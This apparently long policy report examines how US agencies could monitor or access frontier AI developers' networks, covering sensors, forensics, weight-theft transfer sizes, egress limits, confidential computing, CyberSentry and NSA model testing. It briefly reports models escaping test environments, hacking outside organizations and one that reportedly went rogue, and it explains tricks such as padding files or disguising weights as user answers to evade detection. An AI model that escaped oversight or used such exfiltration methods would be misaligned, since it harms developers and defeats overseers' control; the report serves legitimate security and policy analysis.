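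Australia may expand its powers further. The minister can already direct a critical infrastructure company to do or stop doing something when there is a security risk but no incident. The minister must first have an adverse security assessment of the company and make sure that officials have tried to negotiate in good faith. The company normally gets at least 28 days to comment. A consultation on changing this power opened in March 2026, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Government proposes 5 changes to SOCI Act* (2026) lists restrictions on high-risk vendors among the proposals. Slay had suggested that the government consider earlier intervention and temporary declarations of national significance.

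## What each kind of access would reveal inside an AI developer

A government sensor on an AI developer's office network would show almost nothing about how the developer trains its models. Responders who examined the developer's servers could see much more, and some of the evidence they copied, such as an image of a storage server, could contain the model weights. None of the cases described so far is known to have involved a frontier AI developer, but companies and researchers have published enough about AI clusters to work out roughly what the same methods would reveal there.

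### The main systems

Developers' networks differ, but most have these five parts:

- an office network, with employees' laptops, email and shared documents;
- code and identity systems, which hold the training software and control who can log in to what;
- a training cluster, made up of thousands of servers with several graphics processors (GPUs) each;
- checkpoint storage, which holds saved copies of models;
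- inference servers, which run finished models and answer users.

The last three are usually in data centers, which may be far from the office and belong to another company. OpenAI, for example, trains models at a site in Texas with Oracle and on Microsoft's supercomputers, according to its *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). A sensor at OpenAI's offices would not cover either.

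This table shows what each observation point could reveal if the agency had access to it.

| | Office network | Code and identity systems | Training cluster | Checkpoint storage | Inference servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor at the edge | Large uploads, known malicious addresses | Times and sources of remote logins | Management traffic | Large transfers out of the building | Amount of user traffic, sometimes its content |
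| Sensor on an internal link | An intruder moving between machines | Which machines contact the login server | Fragments of training data and calculations | Which servers read or save large files | Traffic between servers |
| Host forensics | Malware, documents, saved passwords | Source code, login secrets | Training code, parts of the model | Complete weights | Weights and users' prompts |
| Logs and telemetry | Programs run, files opened | Logins, new permissions | Who started which job | Which account read which checkpoint | Requests and errors |

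### What sensors could see

An edge sensor at the office would work much as it does at any other company. Employees there normally connect to the cluster over an encrypted connection, so the sensor could not read their commands.

Much of the traffic at a data center's edge consists of answers to users. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the Substack author nacicankaya estimates the volume of these answers from figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A group of 256 GPUs could produce about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes with the server's usual formatting, so the group would send about 0.77 gigabits a second. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits a second.

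Encryption may not hide these answers. Users' encrypted connections often end at a separate gateway, and according to nacicankaya, the traffic between the gateway and the data center is often readable. A sensor there could collect customers' prompts unless the developer re-encrypted the traffic. The sensor would still have trouble spotting someone training a copy of the model on its answers, because that person could look like an ordinary heavy user.

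A sensor on the storage network could show when servers load a model, save a checkpoint or read a dataset. This is a good place to look for theft, because an intruder who wants the weights has to read them from somewhere. But the developer's own servers read the same files constantly, so an analyst would have to notice when a machine with no reason to load the model did so. The analyst would probably need the developer's help to know which machines should be loading it.

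The identity system's own logs are usually more informative about logins than any sensor. An intruder who forged login tokens, as the SolarWinds intruders did, could reach a developer's cloud storage without sending anything suspicious across the office network.

### Why the training network stays out of view

Servers in a training cluster have separate network ports for different purposes. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster in which each server has eight GPUs, eight ports for traffic among GPUs, two for storage and a slower one for management. A sensor on the management network is not connected to the cables that carry the training traffic.

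Some developers separate the networks completely. The cluster in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) has one physical network for training and another for datasets, checkpoints and management, so that saving a large file does not slow down training. Other data centers run some of this traffic through shared switches, so an agency would need an accurate network diagram to know what a sensor covered.

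Security software on the servers would not normally see the data that GPUs in different servers exchange. The GPUs exchange it through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory with little involvement from either machine's main processor. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that the cards can move data directly between GPUs without copying it through the servers' main memory. A security program on the main processor might still see which program had set up the transfer.

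Recording all of this traffic is impractical. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit-per-second network card. If every card sent data at full speed, the recording would grow by 10 petabytes a second, the size of 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. The cards are not always that busy, but even 1 percent of that traffic would fill 100 terabytes of disk a second. OpenAI has run a training job on 75,000 GPUs, so the hypothetical cluster is not much larger than real ones.

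Recording a single link would be affordable but would capture only fragments. OpenAI's network protocol spreads the packets of each transfer across many paths, typically 128 to 256, so a tap on one link between switches would capture about 1 percent of a transfer or less. A tap next to a GPU's network card would capture more, because the card has only four or eight links. Each packet includes the memory address it belongs to, so someone who collected all the packets could reassemble the transfer.

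Some traffic never reaches a fiber that an agency could tap. GPUs in the same rack often communicate over copper cables, and copying a copper signal requires equipment that reads it and sends it on. A single group of Google's AI chips can contain more than 9,000 chips, and nacicankaya points out that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one group without its traffic crossing a tap between groups.

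nacicankaya therefore suggests sampling. Optical splitters would copy the light on every accessible link, and a selector would send one link at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. In the example, this captures about 0.01 percent of the traffic. The proposal is meant for checking whether a country is keeping to an agreement on AI, and such a sample can be enough to test a developer's account of what its cluster is doing. It would be a poor way to catch an intruder who copies one file once.

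For detecting theft, though, the gap in coverage is probably less serious than it seems. Weights do cross the training network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), for example, describes software in which servers gather pieces of the weights after each update and rebuild the full set. But if the training network has no outside connection, an intruder who copied weights from it would have to send them out over another network. A sensor on the storage network or at the data center's edge has a better chance of recording the transfer.

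### Sending a one-terabyte model

A model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte if the developer stores each parameter in one byte. That is 8 trillion bits, which take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to send at 10 gigabits a second. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. An edge sensor would record the faster one roughly like this:

`198.51.100.7:40212 → 203.0.113.80:443, TCP, 02:10:05 to 02:24:15, 1.04 TB sent`

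Packet headers and the gaps between packets account for the extra 40 gigabytes and 50 seconds.

The record is good evidence that a machine behind the first address sent about a terabyte to the second. It does not show whether the data were model weights or whether the recipient got a usable copy. The developer might have been backing up files, sending a dataset to a partner or moving its own model to a rented data center.

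An analyst who knew the exact size of the developer's checkpoint files could look for a match in the flow record, but a thief can prevent a match by compressing or padding the files. The storage logs are more useful. If they show that an unfamiliar account read every part of the model at 2 a.m., the flow record becomes much more alarming.

The lack of such a record would not prove that the weights were safe either. Sensors often start a new record at intervals during a long connection, so the 22-hour transfer might appear as dozens of smaller ones. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer would also make up less than 0.02 percent of the estimated traffic from the 200,000-GPU data center. A thief could also halve the size of the weights by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

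### Checkpoints that can resume training

A developer needs more than the weights to continue an interrupted training run. *TierCheck* (2026) puts a full checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion parameters. The weights take up two bytes, a more precise copy of them takes up four, and the remaining eight hold two running averages that Adam, a common training algorithm, uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* uses 12 bytes, since the software can rebuild the less precise weights from the more precise ones.

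| What is copied | Size for a trillion parameters | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Weights, two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| Full checkpoint, 14 bytes per parameter | 14 TB | 3.1 hours | 13 days |

A thief could run the model, or even train it further, without the extra data in a full checkpoint. That data is mainly useful for continuing the original training run exactly where it stopped.

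An investigator who examines only the central storage system may miss the most complete copy of a model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training a smaller model whose full checkpoint was 923 gigabytes, while the weights for answering users were about 225 gigabytes. The software saved the full checkpoint on the training server's own disks rather than on shared storage, which took about 70 seconds, even though the checkpoint would be lost if the server was replaced.

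### What responders could copy or change

An image of a storage server contains everything on its disks, which could include every checkpoint the developer keeps there. An image of a training server could also contain a lot of checkpoint data. Each server in the SAKURAONE cluster has about 31 terabytes of scratch space, enough for two of the 14-terabyte checkpoints, though a developer would normally divide a checkpoint that large among many servers.

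Disk encryption protects model weights only if the keys aren't captured along with the disk. A running server often keeps the keys in memory, which is one of the first things responders try to capture. If an agency images both the encrypted disk and the memory containing the key, it can recover the weights, even though neither image contains them in readable form.

Memory can also contain the weights. On ordinary inference servers, anyone with enough control over the machine can read the weights, prompts and answers in main memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Standard forensic tools copy main memory but not GPU memory. A SAKURAONE server has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so a one-terabyte model would have to be split across at least two servers, and a copy of one server's GPU memory would contain only part of the model.

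Administrator credentials could let responders change things, as the passwords in the 2025 hunt did. At an AI developer, an administrator of the identity system might be able to grant a new account access to the checkpoints, delete logs or alter the training code. A small change to the code or data could affect how the finished model behaves, and would be hard to find afterward.

The credentials also create a risk regardless of the agency's intentions. An intruder who is still on the network when responders log in with powerful accounts may be able to steal those accounts as well.

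### What an investigation needs

To find out how an intruder got in, responders need login records and forensic copies of the machines the intruder used. Those machines are often office computers, which probably do not contain model weights, although a researcher's laptop may well contain source code. Responders may also need a copy of a compromised machine's memory, because some malware never writes itself to disk.

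To find out whether model weights left the developer's network, incident responders need storage logs, flow records and records from any system that limits outgoing traffic, but not the weights themselves.

A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's entire contents. A common type is 32 bytes long, even for a terabyte of weights. If the developer recorded a checkpoint's hash when it saved the file, it can compute the hash again and compare the two to see whether the file has changed since. The agency can watch the developer do this and take away only the two hashes.

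A checkpoint's hash will not reveal tampering if the intruder altered the training code before the developer saved the checkpoint. If the FBI finds a suspected stolen model on a seized server, its hash will not match the original's if the thief has converted the file to another format. In that case, the FBI could bring the seized copy to the developer for comparison, so it would not need a copy of the original.

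The strongest reason to examine the weights directly would be a suspicion that someone had tampered with the model during training. Even then, the agency's specialists could work at the developer's premises, on a machine with no outside connection, and leave with a written report. If prosecutors might need the original evidence, the developer could keep a sealed copy of the disk, and the agency could record the copy's hash so that a court could later check that nobody had altered it.

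For less sensitive systems, a supervised session may be enough. One of the developer's employees runs the commands, and the responder watches and asks for more. The responder can't copy files this way but can still learn from what is on the screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that training methods and design knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or an observed screen.

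Outside evaluators who test models raise a similar problem. RUSI, a British security institute, has worked with governments and AI developers on a matrix of the risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access (RUSI, 2026). A developer could prepare a similar matrix for responders before a breach, when there is more time to debate it.

These alternatives depend on the developer answering honestly and having good logs, and the company in the 2025 hunt didn't have good logs. If an intruder controlled the logging system, or if the suspect was one of the people running the commands, responders would have a reasonable case for taking their own copies. They could still start with the log servers and leave the checkpoint storage until they had a specific reason to examine it.

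### RAND's security levels and what came next

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, shaped much of the later work on protecting weights. It proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for developers facing increasingly capable attackers. It also identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, according to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*.

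RAND extended this framework to algorithmic insights in a July 2026 study that describes 44 kinds of attack and five corresponding levels of protection. Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

The most detailed successor for weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. It sets out what a developer would need to resist a top-priority state operation, which it compares to 1,000 experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. The group wants developers to be able to reach that level of security by 2028 or 2029. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this does not mean their companies have adopted the standard.

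Individual companies have been more cautious in their commitments. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, so it now presents RAND's SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organization GovAI. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a separate section for industry-wide recommendations.

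### The protections developers describe

In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who do not work for a state. Two people have to approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. Anthropic had also begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights, and it can block the traffic if an unusual amount starts to leave.

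Egress limits slow the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. To make a one-terabyte theft take a year, a developer would have to hold outgoing traffic to about 250 kilobits a second. That might be feasible for a cluster that only does research, but the 256 GPUs in nacicankaya's example need about 3,000 times as much to answer users. At that rate, a thief who could disguise the weights as answers could steal them in about three hours.

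Moving the formatting outside the protected area would lengthen the theft to between one and two weeks. A bare token takes up two to four bytes, so the same GPUs could answer users with 6 to 12 megabits a second. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this kind of bandwidth reduction, with the limit enforced in hardware so that an intruder with administrator rights could not raise it. They acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

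Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from whoever runs the server. The chips decrypt the model only inside a protected area and can first prove which software is running there. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference that the computation needs full access to the weights, so they still have to be usable somewhere.

Sources disagree about how completely current chips do this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes weights as encrypted even in GPU memory. According to *CloakLM* (2026), they are unencrypted there, but the chip blocks unauthorized programs from reading them. NVIDIA's older H100 chips left the direct links between GPUs unprotected, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). These differences matter more for someone who can tamper with the hardware than for a responder who logs in to the server,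 because the protected area should keep the responder out either way.

### Whether they would bind a government responder

Developers adopted these measures to stop thieves. The measures don't legally limit what an agency may do, but some would still hinder a responder.

An egress limit applies to any upload, including one to CISA, so it could slow the transfer of legitimate evidence, such as a large packet capture. It would not stop a responder from carrying a disk out of the building. The SL5 draft requires large transfers of weights to travel on encrypted physical media, so the developer would need to control who could take such a disk and who held the key.

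A developer that wants to cooperate can easily satisfy a two-person approval rule by having two employees approve the request. If the developer objects, the rule blocks the responder only as long as the responder cannot change it. A responder with full control of the identity system might be able to add a second approver or turn off the requirement.

Confidential computing is harder to get around. A responder with administrator rights on the server would not normally be able to read the weights, and an image of its main memory should not contain them in readable form. The developer may still be able to provide access by releasing the keys or approving different software. Physical possession of the hardware may also allow access. Thiergart and colleagues point out that manufacturers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

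A developer that followed the SL5 draft would restrict access further. The network that holds the weights would have no outside connection, so responders could not work remotely and a CyberSentry sensor on it could not send data directly to CISA. Systems with direct access to the weights could run only tested and signed software, so the responders' forensic tools would have to be tested and signed too. A responder without the highest level of vetting would need an escort.

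Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this exists today. Anthropic removes some details from its public security roadmap to avoid helping attackers. An agency preparing for a breach would have to ask each developer which forensic tools could run on its protected servers and who could approve them at short notice.

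## Routes by which US agencies could reach an AI developer's systems

No US agency has a general power to put a sensor on an AI developer's network or send responders into it. An agency could get in with a warrant or with the developer's consent, either through CyberSentry or after a breach. The government's closest known contact with frontier developers is testing their models before release, which began in 2024 and expanded under an executive order of June 2, 2026. Testing gives an agency access to a model but not to the network where the developer built it, so testers may not know whether someone has copied the model.

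### CyberSentry and a data center's machinery

A developer would have to qualify for CyberSentry through the control systems for its data centers' power and cooling. These systems open circuit breakers, start backup generators and adjust pumps and chillers. A data center that produces and distributes electricity from its own gas turbines fits the statute's description of an industrial process better than one that only cools servers.

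The control systems must also support a national critical function. CISA's list of these functions includes providing information technology products and services. A developer could argue that its chillers support this function, because servers soon shut down without cooling. That argument is reasonable for a data center whose models serve hospitals or banks, but weaker for one that only trains models. CISA would also need the resources to take on another partner, and the proposed budget cut would make that harder.

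Some developers would not meet the ownership requirement because they train models in data centers that other companies run. The company that runs the data center would have to make the request.

If a developer did qualify, the sensors would start on the network that carries commands to the pumps and breakers. Monitoring can extend to information systems that support the control systems. That doesn't include the training cluster, which relies on the chillers but doesn't support the systems that control them. But the statute's wording on other services is loose, so with the developer's full cooperation, the sensors could perhaps also cover its storage network, where they might record a large transfer of model weights.

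Even a sensor that monitored only the power equipment could show roughly when a training run started and stopped, though not what the developer was training. The readings would reveal the timing because thousands of GPUs draw much more electricity when they are working than when they are idle.

The statute's bar on customer data would cover more of the data at an AI developer than at a water utility. Section 2702 protects content that a company stores or processes for the public, which on a natural reading includes the prompts and files people send to a chatbot. The developer could not let a sensor copy this content in readable form without the users' consent or another exception. The protection for processed content applies only if the provider holds it solely to provide that service, so it is less clear how the bar would apply to a developer that also trains models on its users' chats.

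The bar does not cover the developer's own property, such as model weights, source code and training records, because these are not customers' communications. Their protection would depend on what the developer and CISA agreed.

No AI developer is publicly known to have joined CyberSentry. CISA does not publish its partners' names, but information technology was not among the sectors that Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore named in 2025.

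A newer arrangement may suit developers better. In June 2026, President Trump told the NSA director and other senior officials to develop partnerships within 120 days with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), these partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, better security for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The NSA offers those contractors a free service that blocks lookups of malicious domain names. A developer that used it might reveal which domains its computers look up, but not the contents of its files. It is unclear which developers, if any, have joined.

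### Help after a breach

An AI developer that discovers an intruder can invite CISA or the FBI to respond, on the same terms as any other company. The responders could access whatever the developer opened to them, which could include complete images of servers that hold model weights.

There does not appear to be a documented case of an FBI or CISA team working inside an AI developer's network. It may still have happened, because neither the company nor the agency would have to announce it. CISA did not name the infrastructure operator in its 2025 advisory.

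Developers have reasons to call US agencies for help. Someone planted a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more attempts.

The companies have responded partly by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for a team that monitors the company's staff. Former officials may know whom to contact in government, but hiring them does not give their old agencies access to the company's systems.

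The closest thing to a test case came in July 2026, when OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which one of its models had reportedly gone rogue. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). That summer, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others also said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

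In these incidents the attack came from the developer's own systems, so the developer's logs are evidence about a break-in at another company. In the June 2 order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally. A developer's lawyers might therefore be even more cautious about inviting federal agents in than the lawyers for a hacked pipeline company would be.

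Private organizations have done some of the outside testing and incident response for AI developers so far. Critics told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, for this work, and asked why the companies don't use established incident response firms. With either kind of organization, an agency would depend on a private intermediary, as CISA depended on Mandiant after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

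In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test "super intelligence" agents, the administration's preferred term for highly capable AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions. A control incident originates in an AI system and can cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer or its data.

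Several of the practices would help a later investigation. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to limit which outside addresses agents can contact, route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and look for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. They also advise developers to collect and retain evidence and to notify the government. A developer that followed all of this advice should have better records than the operator in the 2025 hunt, but the guidance gives no agency the right to examine them.

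The amount of data would also be an obstacle. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in test environments, because there is too much data for people to review. Government responders would have to work through the same records, probably without the developer's tools.

CISA helped write the guidance but is not on the White House's new AI task force, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). Experts said the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. Developers may find it more natural to call the NSA, with which they already discuss their models, even though it has no lead role in responding to such breaches.

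### Warrants and other compulsory powers

With probable cause, the FBI can get a warrant to search a developer's servers, and a broad one could cover storage that holds model weights. Rule 41 would allow a remote search if agents had a technical way in. A subpoena is narrower, because the company hands over specified records and nobody from the agency logs in. California's attorney general served one on OpenAI in the fall of 2026 to get details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state had opened its investigation after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks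 to Consumers* (2026). Neither inquiry is publicly known to involve entering a network. US law has no close equivalent of Australia's power to work on a company's machines during an attack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a more limited power, under which developers would notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident and the agency could obtain enough information to investigate.

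### Model testing under the June 2026 order

Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department test their models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does the testing and has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name. The June order gave the NSA a central role and introduced a classified threshold.

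Trump set out a voluntary program for giving the government early access to AI models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and decide what level makes it a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates individual models after consulting CISA and others. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defenses. The developer and the government select those partners together.

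The order also states that the section does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This clause limits what agencies can claim under the order but does not affect their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners after the 30 days, and the developer could agree to let the government keep its access. The 30 days are therefore not a waiting period before public release. An earlier version of the order reportedly set the period at 90 days, which companies disliked.

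The White House reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on August 4, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies had agreed to the framework but the administration did not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. An official would not say when the testing would take effect, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

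The White House told developers that the program excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that this exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones.

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part in the program or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. His remarks did not establish that the program was fully operating, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Kosiba was talking about obtaining and using commercial models, and he did not mention developers' networks in the reported remarks.

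### What testers receive

The order refers to "access" without defining it. The word could cover three arrangements, which carry very different risks for the developer.

| Arrangement | Where the weights are | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | With the developer or its cloud provider | Send prompts and read the answers |
| Running it in a government environment | On machines the government owns or rents | Test it in private; copying the weights may be possible, depending on the controls |
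| Receiving the weights | With the agency | Run, study or alter the model without the developer |

The public evidence does not show which of these the NSA's testers use. Defense One mentions two possibilities, a service that the company controls and a version inside a government environment. According to an HPCwire report that PixelMind AI republished, CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, and the developers supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. A classified test could mean that a copy of the model runs on machines cleared for secrets, or that testers use a protected connection to the developer's service.

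A "government environment" may be outside government buildings. Intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud and lack adequate facilities for the newest chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A contractor may therefore hold the model weights on an agency's behalf.

Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, during a dispute over export controls. This suggests that they were using a service someone else could switch off, although an order to stop using the model could have had the same effect if the NSA held its own copy.

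No public source shows that testers under the June order receive a model's weights. Testers can measure hacking ability without them by giving the model a practice target and seeing whether it breaks in. Weights would be more useful for studying the model's internal workings. The order requires appropriate protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders, but the terms are in the unpublished framework.

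None of the three arrangements requires a view of the developer's network. A tester would not see who logs in, what code the developer uses or whether the developer has a stronger, undisclosed model. A CyberSentry sensor might reveal that someone was stealing the model, but not what the model could do. An agency that received the weights would have the file a thief most wants, possibly without connecting to the developer's network.

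### The NSA and unreleased models

On December 6, 2026, Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei does not name the models or explain what legal power, if any, the officials used. If the report is accurate, the program is less voluntary in practice than the order suggests.

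According to the same report, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

The government seems to have known about this research because the companies disclosed it. Tests of finished models would not necessarily have revealed it, and they could not confirm that a developer had stopped the research. An agency would need records of what was running on the developer's cluster to check that, and no known program provides them.

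On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. A practical attack based on such weaknesses could let any agency or intruder that had kept full packet captures read some of the old encrypted traffic in them.

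### Whether developers can defend themselves

People who want closer government involvement argue that a company cannot match a foreign intelligence service by itself. A developer cannot intercept its attackers' communications or check an applicant's name against classified files. The White House's June memorandum lists joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone" as one possible form of help. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the encryption research from the labs, which VandeHei notes are responsible for their own security.

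Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, made a separate argument for access to the models. He said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to those useful for hacking and cyberdefense, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). If a new model can find flaws in military networks, their defenders would want to know before an adversary gets a similar model.

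A skeptic can reply that much of this help doesn't require the government to see inside the company. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services apparently worked without government access to customers' traffic, and vetting applicants doesn't require access to the company's servers. Each agency with a copy of the weights is also another place they could be stolen from. In 2016 and 2017, for example, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA.

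Supporters have a good argument for network sensors, because shared indicators would not have revealed the suspicious cameras, which Livermore's researchers found by studying traffic from real networks. That justifies sharing traffic and logs with an agency, but not the weights, which would rarely help anyone find an intruder.

### Voluntary access as leverage

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to remove them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount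 to licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to one that falls out with the administration.

The legal basis for the June 12 action looks weak. The Harvard Law Review describes export-control law as a strained fit for restricting a model. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June 12 action arbitrary and says it apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, not a formal test.

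The government can also apply pressure through procurement, research funding and classified deployments, according to Campus Technology. In the June memorandum, Trump directed officials responsible for national security systems to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action.

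Officials could in principle apply this pressure to networks as well as models. CISA cannot order a developer to accept a CyberSentry sensor, but a developer that depends on federal contracts and export decisions may hesitate to refuse one. Its consent would then satisfy the statute's wording, even though the company had little choice. There is no public evidence that officials have tried this.

Defenders of the program can say that officials faced a real danger and had no suitable law. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Next Web reports that supporters of early testing argue a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years late. VandeHei considers the quiet cooperation on encryption "smart, proactive thinking". Publicity might have helped someone exploit the weaknesses before companies could replace the encryption.

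The critics don't agree on a remedy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary testing through CAISI because it expects any point of regulatory control to become a political tool for a later administration. That is a serious objection to a licensing law, but informal pressure can also become a political tool, and a company that gives in to a private request has no ruling to appeal.

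### Officials, insiders and outside observers

Some critics worry more about officials and companies working together than about officials dominating the companies. Just Security argues that the order could let the White House and a few leading developers keep the strongest models to themselves indefinitely, since it sets no criteria for trusted partners and no date for wider release. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and Just Security concedes that the order may end up having no effect.

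A developer's own leaders could also misuse a model. They could use an unreleased one to hack a competitor, or have a few trusted employees train it to favor their interests in secret. Employees who noticed might be afraid to report it. An outside observer with access to the logs would make this harder to hide, which is a strong argument for outside access even if one distrusts the current administration.

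An NSA team that reported only to the White House would be unlikely to expose a scheme that involved the White House, and might even alert officials to an opportunity they had not known they had. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch mistakes in the testing program, because the NSA director has authority over both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. It proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not take money from the developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. However, the centers depend on government funding, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the administration.

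Publishing test results would be another check. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Tests before release are a poor way to catch misuse by insiders. The order ties the government's access to a planned release, so leaders who wanted to exploit a model privately could avoid the tests by not releasing it. Observers would learn more from logs of who ran the company's internal models and what they asked for, and from records of changes to the training code. They could study these on the developer's premises without copying any weights. They would also need the right to report to someone besides the president and the company's board, such as a court or a committee of Congress.
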